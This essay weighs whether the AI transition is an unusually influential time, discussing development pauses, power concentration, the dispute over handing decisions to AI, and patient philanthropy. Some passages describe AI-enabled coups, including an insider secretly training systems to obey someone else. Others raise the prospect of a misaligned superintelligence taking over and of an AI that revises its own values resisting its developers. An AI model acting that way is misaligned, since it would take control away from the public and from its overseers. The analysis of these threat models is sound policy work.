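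If a generation of AI models takes three months, a 14-day wait makes it about 15% longer, while a 90-day wait roughly doubles it. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the 14-day offer inadequate. Häggström optimistically supposes that AI will need six more generations after self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, whereas six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 1 to 1.5 years, close to what Amodei asked for in September. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

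Even a short wait would set a minimum generation time. If it were 14 days, there could be at most 26 generations a year, which would rule out the infinite growth in Ord's equations. But Anthropic's promise applies only to its own new models that advance the frontier. Engineers could still improve the software around an existing model without waiting.

How much a delay helps also depends on how slowly institutions work. In the example of the illegal orders, lengthening the one-year transition to two years would give the legislature its first chance to amend the rule and lower the risk from 50% to 40%. An 84-day delay would achieve nothing because the legislature would still run out of time.

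Ord would prefer a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause. He argues that a pause suggests development will resume automatically, whereas a moratorium continues until society decides there is a compelling case for ending it. He acknowledges that a moratorium could backfire if companies kept accumulating computing power and stood ready to race when it ended. People would then have more time to prepare for the transition but less time to correct their mistakes once it began.

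## How concentrated decision-making affects who has leverage

A longer transition helps only the people who can do something with the extra time. In the example of the illegal orders, a company that retrained its model every three months could still fix a flaw after the legislature had lost its chance. Many people who expect the transition to be decisive think this will be typical. They argue that a few AI companies and governments will make most of the lasting choices, so influencing those few is worth far more than taking part in ordinary politics.

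Concentrating decisions in fewer hands doesn't necessarily increase a campaigner's expected influence. Suppose ten equal powers are developing AI, and a campaigner can raise one power's chance of adopting a protection for minorities by ten percentage points. If one of the ten will end up ruling the world, and each is equally likely to do so, the campaigner has a one-in-ten chance of having influenced the eventual ruler, so the world's chance of getting the protection rises by one point. If the ten instead divide the world permanently, the chance rises by ten points in a tenth of the world, which is just as valuable if what matters is how much of the world has the protection.

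Concentrated decision-making gives more leverage to people who can predict which power will win, or who already work for it. A campaigner who identified a power with a 60% chance of ruling the world could do six times as much good by trying to influence it as by trying to influence one with a 10% chance.

### Routes to concentrated power

Power is still fairly spread out. In *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours article, Hadshar (2025) points out that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. To match everyone else combined, a country with a quarter would have to grow threefold relative to the rest of the world, and a company with 1% would have to grow 99-fold.

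A small lead could widen that far if growth keeps speeding up. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that the country ahead in AI might gain a decisive advantage this way without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Suppose two economies follow the same path, with one three months behind. If both double every year, the leader is always 19% larger. But if the first doubling takes twelve months, the second six, the third three and so on, the same three-month lag covers more and more growth. The leader is then 19% larger after its first doubling, 41% larger after its second, twice as large after its third and almost three times as large after its fourth.

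The gap closes if growth levels off, because the follower reaches the same plateau three months later. A leader may also find it hard to grow alone, because selling its AI abroad speeds up its rivals, while refusing to trade gives up a large source of its own growth. The lead therefore matters most if the leader uses it to gain something that latecomers can't later take from it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that the leader could, for example, buy up the best sites for power stations, build huge solar farms on the high seas, or write international rules that suit it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the growth of Russia, which increased its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. Russia still holds most of that land, despite several political upheavals since.

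Leverage also depends on whose cooperation rulers need. A dictator relies on soldiers, police and officials to arrest protesters and collect taxes, and if enough of them refuse, the regime falls. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this check by replacing these people. The danger could come from a head of government who orders AI systems loyal to the office, or from a company insider who secretly trains them to obey someone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a company at the technological frontier might build an automated force from scratch.

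This route requires robots that can really replace soldiers, which don't yet exist, and it fails if those robots have been designed to refuse illegal orders. A government could also buy its systems from several suppliers and have each check the others' work, so that no single insider could control them all.

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In one scenario from Hadshar's interview with 80,000 Hours, elections continue and voters grow richer. They choose whichever candidate offers them the most, while a handful of people decide foreign policy, investment and what information the public sees. Her interviewer, Qureshi, describes her as asking whether elections will "continue to matter at all". Courts and parliaments developed their checks over centuries to restrain people working at human speed, and Hadshar doubts these checks will automatically work against vast numbers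 of fast AI workers.

Finally, one state or alliance might come to dominate the others, whoever rules within it. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill expects this even if no small group seizes power, because he thinks an intelligence explosion would turn a small lead into a decisive one. The dominant power could then use AI to entrench itself. That power might be authoritarian, since authoritarian governments can make their citizens consume less and invest more, and can ignore environmental rules, so their industry might grow faster once robots can build factories.

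MacAskill's forecast relies on accelerating growth, and Ord's doubts about an intelligence explosion count against it. If AI makes every economy grow faster but at a steady rate, a country with a three-month lead stays only modestly ahead. But AI could replace soldiers and officials without an intelligence explosion, so power could become very concentrated within countries while remaining divided between them.

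### Who can reach the decision-makers

MacAskill's farmer in the Central African Republic has no access to the opportunities that might make the present influential. Concentrated decision-making would put many more people in the farmer's position, including most citizens of rich countries. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill 2019), the first version of his argument, quotes C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, which anticipated something similar. Lewis imagined one generation gaining the power to make its descendants whatever it pleases. He thought that even within that generation, a tiny minority would hold the power, so the conquest of nature would mean the rule of "a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions of men".

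Suppose a company employee, a legislator and an ordinary voter in the same democracy all want the government's AI systems to refuse illegal orders. The employee drafts the guidelines for the company's models, which make up a quarter of the government's systems, and has a 10% chance of getting this requirement included. The legislator has a 2% chance of casting the deciding vote on a law that would impose it on all the government's systems. The voter has a one in ten million chance of deciding which party governs, and one party is 20 percentage points more likely than the other to pass the law.

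On these invented figures, the employee adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance that any given system will refuse, the legislator adds 2, and the voter adds 0.000002. The employee therefore has more than a million times as much influence as the voter. The exact ratio means little, but no plausible numbers would bring the voter's influence close to that of the other two.

Despite the employee's advantage, their influence is much less secure than the legislator's. An executive can strike out the clause, or the next revision of the guidelines can drop it, whereas a law binds the company until the legislature repeals it. The employee may also be replaceable. If the company would otherwise have hired someone who wrote the same clause, the employee's effect is zero, however many people use the model. People can easily overlook this about jobs at AI companies because the work itself is important.

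Voters together also have more power than the calculation suggests, because a party that needs ten million votes has to offer those voters something. They could lose this power in Hadshar's scenario, since officials who can govern without the public's labour, taxes or obedience have less reason to care what the public wants. Some people in the transition could therefore be among the most influential in history, while the typical person has less influence than a voter has today.

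This is why the advice for a few people differs from the advice for everyone else. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* counts the problem among the world's most pressing, but says most people should bear it in mind rather than work on it directly, partly because badly executed plans could backfire. It adds that working on the problem is probably the best option for someone who is well placed to do so.

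People without access to decision-makers can try to gain it by changing careers, funding a research group that advises ministers, or organising enough voters to put pressure on a party. But a smaller group of decision-makers has less attention to give, and many other people are now competing for it.

### The crowding problem

In a 2019 debate with Ord, MacAskill said he found three things extraordinary about the hinge claim: that almost everything about the fate of the universe would be decided at one point in time, that this point would be roughly now, and that almost nobody would see this except a very small group that happens to include the two of them. He wanted extraordinary evidence before believing all three.

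In the same exchange, he said the small number of people trying to influence the long-run future was a reason to think that those who did might be unusually influential. So the lack of interest made the hinge claim harder to believe, but it also made acting on the claim more valuable if it was true.

Companies, the UN and the public now show interest in AI's risks. Reuters reports that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies made with President Trump in September 2026. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks. That month, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI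 in every one. In one of the polls it gathered, from September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

MacAskill's suspicion that only a few people could see the stakes is therefore much less convincing now. But influentialness measures the good that one more unit of resources does, which can fall even as the stakes rise. Suppose the good people achieve is proportional to the stakes times the logarithm of their total effort. One more unit then does good in proportion to the stakes divided by the effort already going in. If the stakes are ten times as high as people thought in 2019, but a hundred times as much effort now goes into the problem, an extra unit does a tenth as much good as people would have estimated then.

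Effort on opposing sides can have the same effect. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, and both sides increase their effort tenfold, their chances don't change, but an extra unit of effort on either side matters a tenth as much.

In reply to MacAskill's 2019 post, the AI researcher Carl Shulman argued more generally that people achieve more by working on a problem before many others do. Eradicating smallpox did far more good per dollar than the health programmes donors can fund today, because so many people now work on global health. Likewise, founding a field such as AI safety achieves much more per person than making it 1% larger later. He compared this to financial markets, where an investment stops earning unusually high returns once everyone knows about it. This suggests that the best time to influence the transition may have been before most people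 noticed it, even though the decisions come later.

However, some kinds of work become more valuable when other people get involved. In 2019, someone who had written a good standard for auditing AI companies would have had nobody to give it to. Now that companies have to find auditors within weeks, the same document could shape what the auditors look for. Newcomers reduce the leverage of people already in the field most when they do the same work, such as warning that AI is dangerous, and less when they create demand for something few people can supply.

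Much of the new attention is also on other issues. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. Such concerns can slow the companies down, but the people who hold them aren't debating which values an AI-enforced constitution should contain. That narrower question may be nearly as neglected as it was in 2019, but this needs checking, because a public quarrel broke out in November over who should hold power once AI is far more capable than people.

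### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

The quarrel began with an Axios article, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Citing people familiar with the company's internal discussions, Mills wrote that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument for doing so resembles the one for self-driving cars. Its supporters think that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, it becomes irrational or even unethical for people to insist on deciding for themselves.

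Mills also collected past remarks by Amodei. In February he told The New York Times that people would want AI to make "life-critical" decisions, though society would need time to get used to this. In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems decide what to reward in people and distribute resources accordingly, perhaps using judgements derived from human values. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

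Executives at other companies took the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and at a conference that month he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcomed it.

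Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He argued that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy: even if autocracy were more efficient, that would not justify giving up self-determination. According to Castro, he also said the report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of using slogans about human control without changing what they build. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with that criticism. Axios stood by its story and said it had covered Anthropic's response at length. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief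 denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

The executives' stated positions are similar. They all say that people should stay in control, and they are all building systems that take over more and more work. Amodei's distinction is also real, since the passengers in a self-driving car still choose where to go, and a legislature can still decide whether to allow such cars.

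The distinction between doing tasks and governing becomes less useful when AI does enough tasks. Writing one program is a task, but The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September. AI that allocates the budgets of every hospital, school and court comes close to governing, even though allocating one hospital's beds does not. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a process in which people willingly hand over one function after another because AI does each better, and end up with little influence over the whole. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance or politics any more. That could happen without anyone deciding in favour of a handover.

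If people hand over decisions to AI systems, those who shape the systems beforehand have the most influence, and everyone else loses influence with each function they give up. Voters and legislators stay influential for longer if people keep control. The executives debating this in public are among the few who can decide how much their systems take over, so the limits they build into their products matter more than their agreement in principle.

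### If power stays divided

Power may not become concentrated. Several countries and companies might keep up with one another, buy or copy each other's technology, and defend themselves well enough that none could impose its values on the rest. This would weaken the argument for an unusually important window, although it would affect the four premises differently.

If decisions were spread across many companies and governments, values would still be easy to change locally, since each company could retrain its own models and each government could rewrite its own rules. But a reformer who wanted to change humanity's values as a whole would have to succeed with many of them, while rivals pushed the other way. The premise that the transition is unusually plastic would therefore hold more for particular institutions and AI systems than for the world as a whole.

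Whether values persist depends on how the rivals compete. If they can conquer or convert one another, they will keep undoing each other's work, much as rulers always have. If defence is easy, each might keep its territory and values indefinitely, so the share of the world each group held would also last. Competition could also push all of them towards the same values, as Hanson has suggested. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of countries that grow faster by skipping environmental protections or legal protections for digital beings. Others might drop their own protections to keep up.

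Divided power makes it easier to tell which changes are improvements, because people could compare societies that had tried different rules. If one society made a disastrous mistake, the others could learn from it. A single ruler would have no such comparison. But rivals who fear falling behind may adopt changes without waiting to see how they work elsewhere.

If no group can lock in the world's values, people can still change them later. Of the argument's premises, this most weakens the claim that effort does more good during the transition than it would later. The main exception is a permanent division of territory. In that case, helping a decent government secure 11% of the world's resources instead of 10% would have a lasting effect, although a much smaller one than choosing the values of a world government.

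Some work is valuable because power might become concentrated. MacAskill and Moorhouse want countries to agree in advance to share power after AGI, and they suggest spreading data centres and chip production across several democracies. They think such agreements are feasible only before an intelligence explosion. One reason is that a country has a motive to protect the losers while it might be one of them, but loses that motive once it is clearly ahead.

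### Acting without anyone's consent

Even if a few people could shape the values of the far future, they might have no right to do it. Schliesser makes this objection to MacAskill, who writes in *What We Owe the Future* about the values that "we should push towards". He says that MacAskill and his movement presume to act as part of humanity's legislature, although neither living nor future people have authorised them. Schliesser accepts that MacAskill means well and proposes nothing illegal. But he argues that forcing people to take part in ends they find repugnant seriously wrongs them, and that MacAskill's plans pay too little attention to those who would feel this way.

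MacAskill wants people in the future to be open to exploring different moral views. Schliesser points out that many people aren't, and that real pluralism has to tolerate them too. A religious community that wants to hand down its beliefs unchanged might see an AI trained to encourage moral exploration as an attack on its way of life.

An opportunity to shape values can exist even if using it would be wrong, so the objection doesn't show that the window is closed. But it does affect how much good someone can expect to do by using it. Schliesser predicts that people who feel ignored will resist, and resistance makes a change less likely to last. If an employee drafting a model's guidelines slips in a contested moral view and users find out, the company may remove it within weeks and trust the drafters less afterward.

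One reply is that if conscientious employees refuse to write a model's guidelines, someone else at the company will write them, so the public still doesn't get to decide. Future people also can't consent to anything we do, and every generation has shaped the next without permission. This is a fair defence of taking part, but not of every way of doing so. Parents who teach their children a religion leave them able to abandon it, whereas making a belief impossible to abandon takes away a freedom that earlier generations had no power to remove.

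So the objection is strongest against using the window to settle contested moral questions, and weakest against using it to keep them open. MacAskill would rather remove the risk of lock-in altogether. He argues that if everyone could see that no group could lock in its values permanently, nobody would need to race to do it first. That aim is easier to defend to people who disagree with him, because it would protect them from their opponents too.

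Someone with power still has to decide how to share it, and 80,000 Hours warns that people in authority may remove safeguards that become inconvenient. Spreading data centres across democratic countries, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, might prevent a dictatorship, but it would also favour those countries. Hadshar counts almost six billion people in countries without free and fair elections, and the arrangement would not give them a vote on what the AI systems in those data centres are trained to value.

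## Whether later, better-informed actors would have more influence

People could have every right to shape the future's values and still choose bad ones. Acting during the transition makes sense only if they can tell which changes are improvements, and if later people wouldn't do more good with the same resources. MacAskill's second argument against the hinge claim bears on both conditions, because he expects later people to know more than we do and therefore to have more influence.

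### The trend since 1600

MacAskill calls this the inductive argument because it projects a past trend into the future. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Comparable people have had more and more influence over time, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have grown.
2. We should expect knowledge and opportunities to go on growing.
3. So the future people to whom we can pass our resources will probably have more influence than we do.

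MacAskill starts with a well-educated European in 1600. Nobody then knew that asteroids and supervolcanoes were dangers, or could have stopped them. This person believed that werewolves lived in Belgium, that piles of straw produced mice and that a corpse would bleed if its murderer came near. MacAskill considers their moral views, which allowed slavery and violence against heretics, their greatest handicap. He thinks we should clearly prefer that this person had saved their money for us instead of trying to do good with it.

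MacAskill admits that the comparison with 1920 or 1970 is less clear-cut, because by then people could foresee some of the dangers of new technology. But a donor in 1970 had never heard of nuclear winter, which scientists proposed only in the 1980s, and climate scientists had not yet agreed that people were warming the planet. There was little anyone could do about misaligned AI, because nobody knew how well deep learning, the method behind today's systems, would work. Population ethics, which asks how to value lives that might never begin, became a serious field only after Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. MacAskill finds it hard to believe that anyone without that work would reliably have put the survival of humanity ahead of other good causes.

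As a check, he asks how well people could help their own contemporaries, which might have become harder as the world grew richer, and he finds the same trend. In the 1920s nobody could buy cheap lifesaving medicines for the poorest people because the technology didn't exist. By the 1970s it did, and eradicating smallpox turned out to be extremely good value, but donors at the time couldn't reliably tell that programme from the many aid projects that failed.

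Large gaps in our knowledge suggest that the trend has further to go. MacAskill points out that we don't know how large a disaster civilisation could recover from, how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, or how to act when we are unsure which moral theory is right. People who had answered these questions might spend our money very differently, and might even conclude that some of our best-intentioned efforts did harm.

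The historical record is more mixed than this account suggests. In *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ …* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), an interview about when philanthropists should give, Howie Lempel notes that in the decades after the Second World War some donors worked on preventing nuclear war and others on eradicating smallpox. Both still look like excellent choices. Trammell accepts that there are arguments on both sides, but he had already warned that we can identify such donors only in hindsight and don't know which of our own causes will look wise in fifty years.

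Mogensen also objects that MacAskill compares the present with several earlier dates but says little about whether, for example, people in 1600 had more influence than people in 1300. MacAskill's evidence is therefore better support for the claim that the present is unusual than for the claim that influence has risen steadily, and he has argued elsewhere that we should be very reluctant to believe that we are unusual.

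The trend is weakest for shaping values. MacAskill allows that people in 1600 may already have been able to influence values through religious institutions. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell points to an earlier period, around two thousand years ago, when many major religions began. Early Christian leaders met in Jerusalem to decide whether converts had to be circumcised, and their decision affected billions of people. They can hardly have known this, and many early Christians expected the world to end soon, so the moment was pivotal but not very influential in MacAskill's sense.

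The example of John Adams is harder to reconcile with MacAskill's view. According to Trammell, Adams expected the institutions he was helping to found to rule much of the world for millennia. Only two and a half centuries have passed, but those institutions still exist and have influenced many others. If influence over values depends on being present at the founding of something lasting, it need not rise steadily with knowledge, and a person in the transition might have more influence than a much wiser person a century later.

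### Why influence can't keep rising

Shlegeris agrees that influence is probably rising for now, since he expects the year in which someone builds the first superintelligence to matter more than the present one. But he doesn't think the rise can continue in a long-lasting civilisation. Much of our influence comes from our ability to reduce extinction risk, which we have only while that risk is serious. If the risk stayed at 10% per century, humanity would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of surviving for 10,000 years. A civilisation that lasts for millions of years must have brought the risk close to zero fairly early, leaving later members little influence of this kind.

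Values have a similar limit. If people in one century fix values that last, people in later centuries can't choose them again. The shares of the far future's values that each century decides therefore can't add up to more than the whole.

This doesn't refute MacAskill, whose argument only requires influence to rise for as long as we can pass on resources. He expects the growth of knowledge to slow eventually, and thinks it may have been slowing for the past 50 years. Once it levels off, he says, people might well want to spend a large part of their savings at especially pivotal moments. Each generation that waits also has less future left to improve. So he and Shlegeris disagree mainly about when influence will peak, and Shlegeris thinks it could plausibly be this century.

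Shlegeris finds one version of the inductive argument, which he takes from Ord, fairly persuasive. Someone might spend a decade on AI safety and then learn that another danger was worse, that a different part of the problem was critical, or that companies would have done the work anyway. People who wait until AI is closer will make fewer of these mistakes. But this is a reason to build up a field of researchers who will be ready for an event a few decades away, not to keep saving after that event has passed.

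### Trammell's case for waiting

In MacAskill's example, a fund grows 17,000-fold over 200 years, and its share of the world economy grows sevenfold. Waiting also passes the decision from someone with a 60% chance of being right to someone with an 80% chance, which adds 0.2 units of value. If the good a fund can do is proportional to its share of the economy, combining the larger share with the better odds makes waiting more than nine times as good as spending now, mostly because the money grows.

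But it may also become more expensive to do good. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that he expects investment returns to outpace this rise in cost because investors are impatient. Suppose a safe investment pays 6% a year, and making someone better off by the same amount costs 4% more each year because people are getting richer. If investors cared equally about their wellbeing this year and next, they would save more until the return fell to about 4%. The return stays at 6% because they give next year's wellbeing about 2% less weight. A donor who isn't impatient can therefore do about 2% more good by waiting a year. Over two centuries, this advantage compounds to about fiftyfold.

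Trammell illustrates this with land. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% of the price of buying the land. Someone who buys the land and immediately leases it out for a hundred years therefore pays only about a tenth of the price for all use of the land after the lease ends.

Trammell also argues that waiting can do more good even if the money is eventually used badly. In his deliberately unfavourable example, a donor invests for 279 years and then gives the money to a typical investor in a rich country. If incomes grow by 2% a year, that investor will be about 250 times as rich as today's. But a fund growing by 4.4% a year will be about 165,000 times as large, which Trammell calculates is just enough to do more good than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people today. He doesn't recommend this, and the result depends on money still improving people's lives at levels of wealth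 nobody has ever experienced.

A patient donor doesn't have to save everything, though. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives a formula, based on the work of the economist Frank Ramsey and put into this form by Trammell, for the share of a fund to spend each year:

share = (rη − r + δ) / η

Here r is the interest rate, δ is the discount rate, and η measures how quickly extra spending becomes less useful. If η is 1, meaning that every doubling of spending does the same amount of additional good, the share is δ. Even a perfectly patient donor has a discount rate above zero, because something might make the money useless. MacAskill notes that Trammell's model includes the annual risk of extinction or lock-in in δ. If that risk is a constant 0.5%, the donor should spend 0.5% of the fund each year, and if it is 10%, they should spend 10%. Two equally patient donors can therefore disagree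 widely about how much to save because their AI forecasts differ.

Other funders also affect the decision about when to spend. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) analyses funders of the same cause who differ in patience. In the simplest cases, the patient ones spend nothing early on and the impatient ones spend nothing later. Governments and most charities want results soon, so someone who cares about the distant future can leave near-term spending to them. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) concludes that, on standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

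The transition might be one of the exceptions. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that the Covid pandemic was probably not a reason for patient donors to spend, because most of the damage would come within a few years and governments were already willing to pay. He advised such donors to wait for crises with unusually long-lasting effects. The transition would be one of these crises if values become fixed during it. In that case, his model supports saving until the transition and spending during it.

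### Whether saving has improved as fast as spending

Another objection to the inductive argument, from Mogensen, is that the value of investing may have risen just as fast as the value of spending. If it has, the trend is no reason to prefer saving.

This could be true, but only if much of the money is lost before it can be spent. Suppose a unit of spending did 1 unit of good in 1600 and 10 units in 1920. A donor in 1600 who could reliably pass money on to someone in 1920 would have done ten times as much good by saving, even without interest. For saving to be no better than spending in 1600, the donor would have to expect to lose at least nine-tenths of the money.

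Long-lived funds have a mixed record. Trammell mentions that Benjamin Franklin left money for Boston and Philadelphia to invest for a few hundred years. Philadelphia seems to have spent its share after about a century, while Boston kept much of its share in bonds that paid little. Another American set up a trust to pay his descendants in a thousand years, but his children sued after he died and a judge let them have the money. Foundations and religious institutions have lasted better than family trusts. However, American foundations have to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year, so one that earned 5% would never grow.

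If a fund has even a 1% chance each year of being lost or taken over by people with other aims, it has only about a 13% chance of surviving for 200 years as its founder intended. That cancels the sevenfold gain in its share of the economy. Mogensen's objection is therefore much stronger against saving for centuries than against saving for a decade, over which the same risk would reduce the expected value by only about a tenth.

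### When lock-in comes first

A fund can also survive but be useless because values have already become fixed. Suppose a campaigner must choose which of two constitutions to support. The better one is worth 1 unit and the worse one is worth nothing. She has a 60% chance of picking the better one, while her successors would have an 80% chance. If p is the probability that lock-in happens before they can act, waiting is worth 0.8 × (1 − p). This equals 0.6, the value of acting now, when p is 25%, so any larger chance of lock-in outweighs the gain from better knowledge.

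The threshold rises if her resources grow while she waits. The table assumes that her share of the world's resources grows by 1% a year and that the good she does is proportional to it. The threshold also rises if choosing the wrong constitution does harm, because better knowledge is then worth more. If a wrong choice does as much harm as a right one does good, acting now is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while acting with her successors' knowledge is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

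| Length of the wait | Chance of lock-in that cancels the gain, if a wrong choice is worthless | If a wrong choice is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 29% | 68% |
| 50 years | 54% | 80% |
| 200 years | 90% | 95% |

These figures may overstate the value of long waits, because they assume that a unit of resources has the same effect at both times. Suppose a unit has ten times as much effect on lasting values during the transition as it would 200 years later. If a wrong choice is worthless, acting during the transition is worth 10 × 0.6 = 6 units, while waiting is worth 7.3 × 0.8, or about 5.8, even with no chance of lock-in. So if resources do have that much more effect during the transition, there is a good reason to act then, even if later people will be wiser and richer.

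The five-year row might be realistic if AI systems were advising people, even though people rarely become so much better at moral and political decisions in five years.

### Waiting for better AI

MacAskill wrote the inductive argument with later generations in mind. If AI progress continues, the better-informed actors may exist within a few years, and some of them won't be human. A donor could then benefit from their knowledge without needing a trust that lasts for centuries.

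The falling price of AI work is another reason to wait a short time. If the tenfold yearly fall in running costs reported in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* continues, money saved for two years will buy about a hundred times as much of the same work, a far better return than any ordinary investment. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that philanthropists might spend very large sums just before AGI arrives on having AI systems research the biggest strategic and philosophical questions. This assumes that AI becomes good enough at such questions in time for people to use the answers.

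A more ambitious proposal is to leave nearly everything to superintelligence. As MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the reasoning, a misaligned superintelligence will take over, and other preparations won't matter. If superintelligence does what people want, they can ask it to solve the remaining problems. On this view, the only thing worth working on beforehand is making superintelligence safe.

They accept this for some problems. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery, searching for drugs without it now helps only the people who need them before AI takes over the search. They also think there is limited value in preparing now for technology that reshapes people's preferences, because it will probably arrive late. This concession matters because such technology could be one of the most powerful ways to make values last. They would still like a few people to become experts in it.

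But some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them, and for these, timing matters more than how wise later advisers are. A group might use systems of intermediate ability to seize a country or a company. A later superintelligence could perhaps work out how to restore a fair balance of power, but it would belong to the people who had seized power. AI might also disrupt public debate before anyone has AI that can help govern its effects.

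People can sometimes delay a decision until better advice is available, or get that advice sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system, at least for a while, so that nations could consult superintelligence before dividing up the stars. They also want to bring some forms of AI help forward. If governments gathered the right data and changed their purchasing rules now, officials might be able to use good AI advice a few months earlier, which could be valuable in a period of very rapid change.

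### What people can only settle beforehand

For other problems, the solution will stop being available before superintelligence arrives, partly because countries will already have set precedents. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and that the last major treaty on outer space has hardly changed in nearly 60 years. If a new space treaty lasts as long, its drafters will influence how countries divide up resources that nobody can reach yet.

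Another reason is that people and institutions change slowly. Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians and chief executives usually hold their jobs for years. Whoever holds these jobs when superintelligence arrives will decide what to ask it and whether to follow its advice. They will also rely on what they already know, since they may not have time to learn the background once events speed up.

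Agreements to share power are the clearest case. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that the United States and China each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if they win the race to superintelligence. While neither knows who will win, both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of having all of them. The average is the same, but 20% would already be an enormous fortune, and the gamble has an 80% chance of leaving them with nothing. The winner would no longer have this reason to share once the race was over.

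Better advice wouldn't solve this problem. A superintelligent adviser might correctly tell the winner that sharing was no longer in its interest. People today may know less than the winner's advisers and still be better placed to reach a fair agreement, because they don't yet know whether they will be the winner. This is the best counterexample to the inductive argument, since this decision, unlike most, is easier to make well without knowing the outcome.

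The agreement still has to bind the winner later, because a promise the winner could ignore would have little lasting effect, however fair it was. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that making such commitments credible is very hard, though AI might help.

### Whether AI advisers would inherit our errors

Someone who waits for AI advice assumes that the advisers won't just repeat the mistakes of the people who trained them. Imagine that well-educated Europeans had built a chatbot in 1600. They would have trained it on their own books and rewarded the answers they found convincing. It might still have worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, because astronomers' predictions would have failed and shown where the books were wrong. But no similar test would have shown that the books were wrong about slavery. The trainers would have rewarded the chatbot for defending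 slavery eloquently, and its users might have become more confident in a terrible view.

In Forethought's essay, MacAskill proposes giving AI a good way of thinking about morality instead of a finished set of moral beliefs. An AI with a somewhat mistaken method of reflection might correct it and eventually reach the right view, but an AI committed to a somewhat mistaken view will probably want to preserve it. Developers would therefore have more room for error if they tried to make an AI that wanted to do whatever is really good but was unsure what that is.

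He doubts that companies will build such an AI. They want models that make predictable moral judgements, stay close to accepted opinion and avoid controversy. Safety is another reason, since an AI that revises its own moral views might decide to resist its developers. The features that make an AI adviser acceptable to today's public could therefore make it less likely to discover where that public is wrong.

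Having more advisers won't necessarily help. If nine people each have an 80% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if the nine are copies of one model and all make the same mistakes, the majority will still be right only 80% of the time. Models from different companies may not be much more independent if those companies train them on similar text and reward similar answers.

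In a comment on MacAskill's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), Wei Dai writes that people disagree strongly about which arguments are good, as well as about which values are right. He thinks most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values well, and that AI will probably make things worse or not improve them enough. In his view, solving this problem would require at least a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, one so convincing that everyone came to accept it.

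This sets the bar very high. People have made what most of us now regard as moral progress without first agreeing on how to do philosophy. Opponents of slavery used religious arguments, economic arguments and eyewitness accounts, and didn't need the same ones to persuade everyone. AI could help in similarly modest ways. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20% for a couple of months. That is encouraging for questions of fact, where an adviser can point to evidence, but it gives much less reason to expect good advice about which values ought to last.

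Better advice would help later actors only if they followed it. MacAskill thinks society could rely on AI advisers too much or too little, and he guesses that too little is more likely. Officials might distrust them, lack permission to use them, or follow only advice they already agreed with. Officials can already consult impartial experts, but they often choose people they know personally who are loyal to them and share their ideology. So the successors in the earlier example might have access to knowledge that would give them an 80% chance of being right, and still choose no better than the campaigner.

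### Viatopia

If later people may be wiser but might lose the chance to choose, one response is to protect that chance, as Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposes. A viatopia is a stage on the way to a near-best future, and people can aim for it without knowing what that future looks like. MacAskill compares them to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but can see that a good education will be useful.

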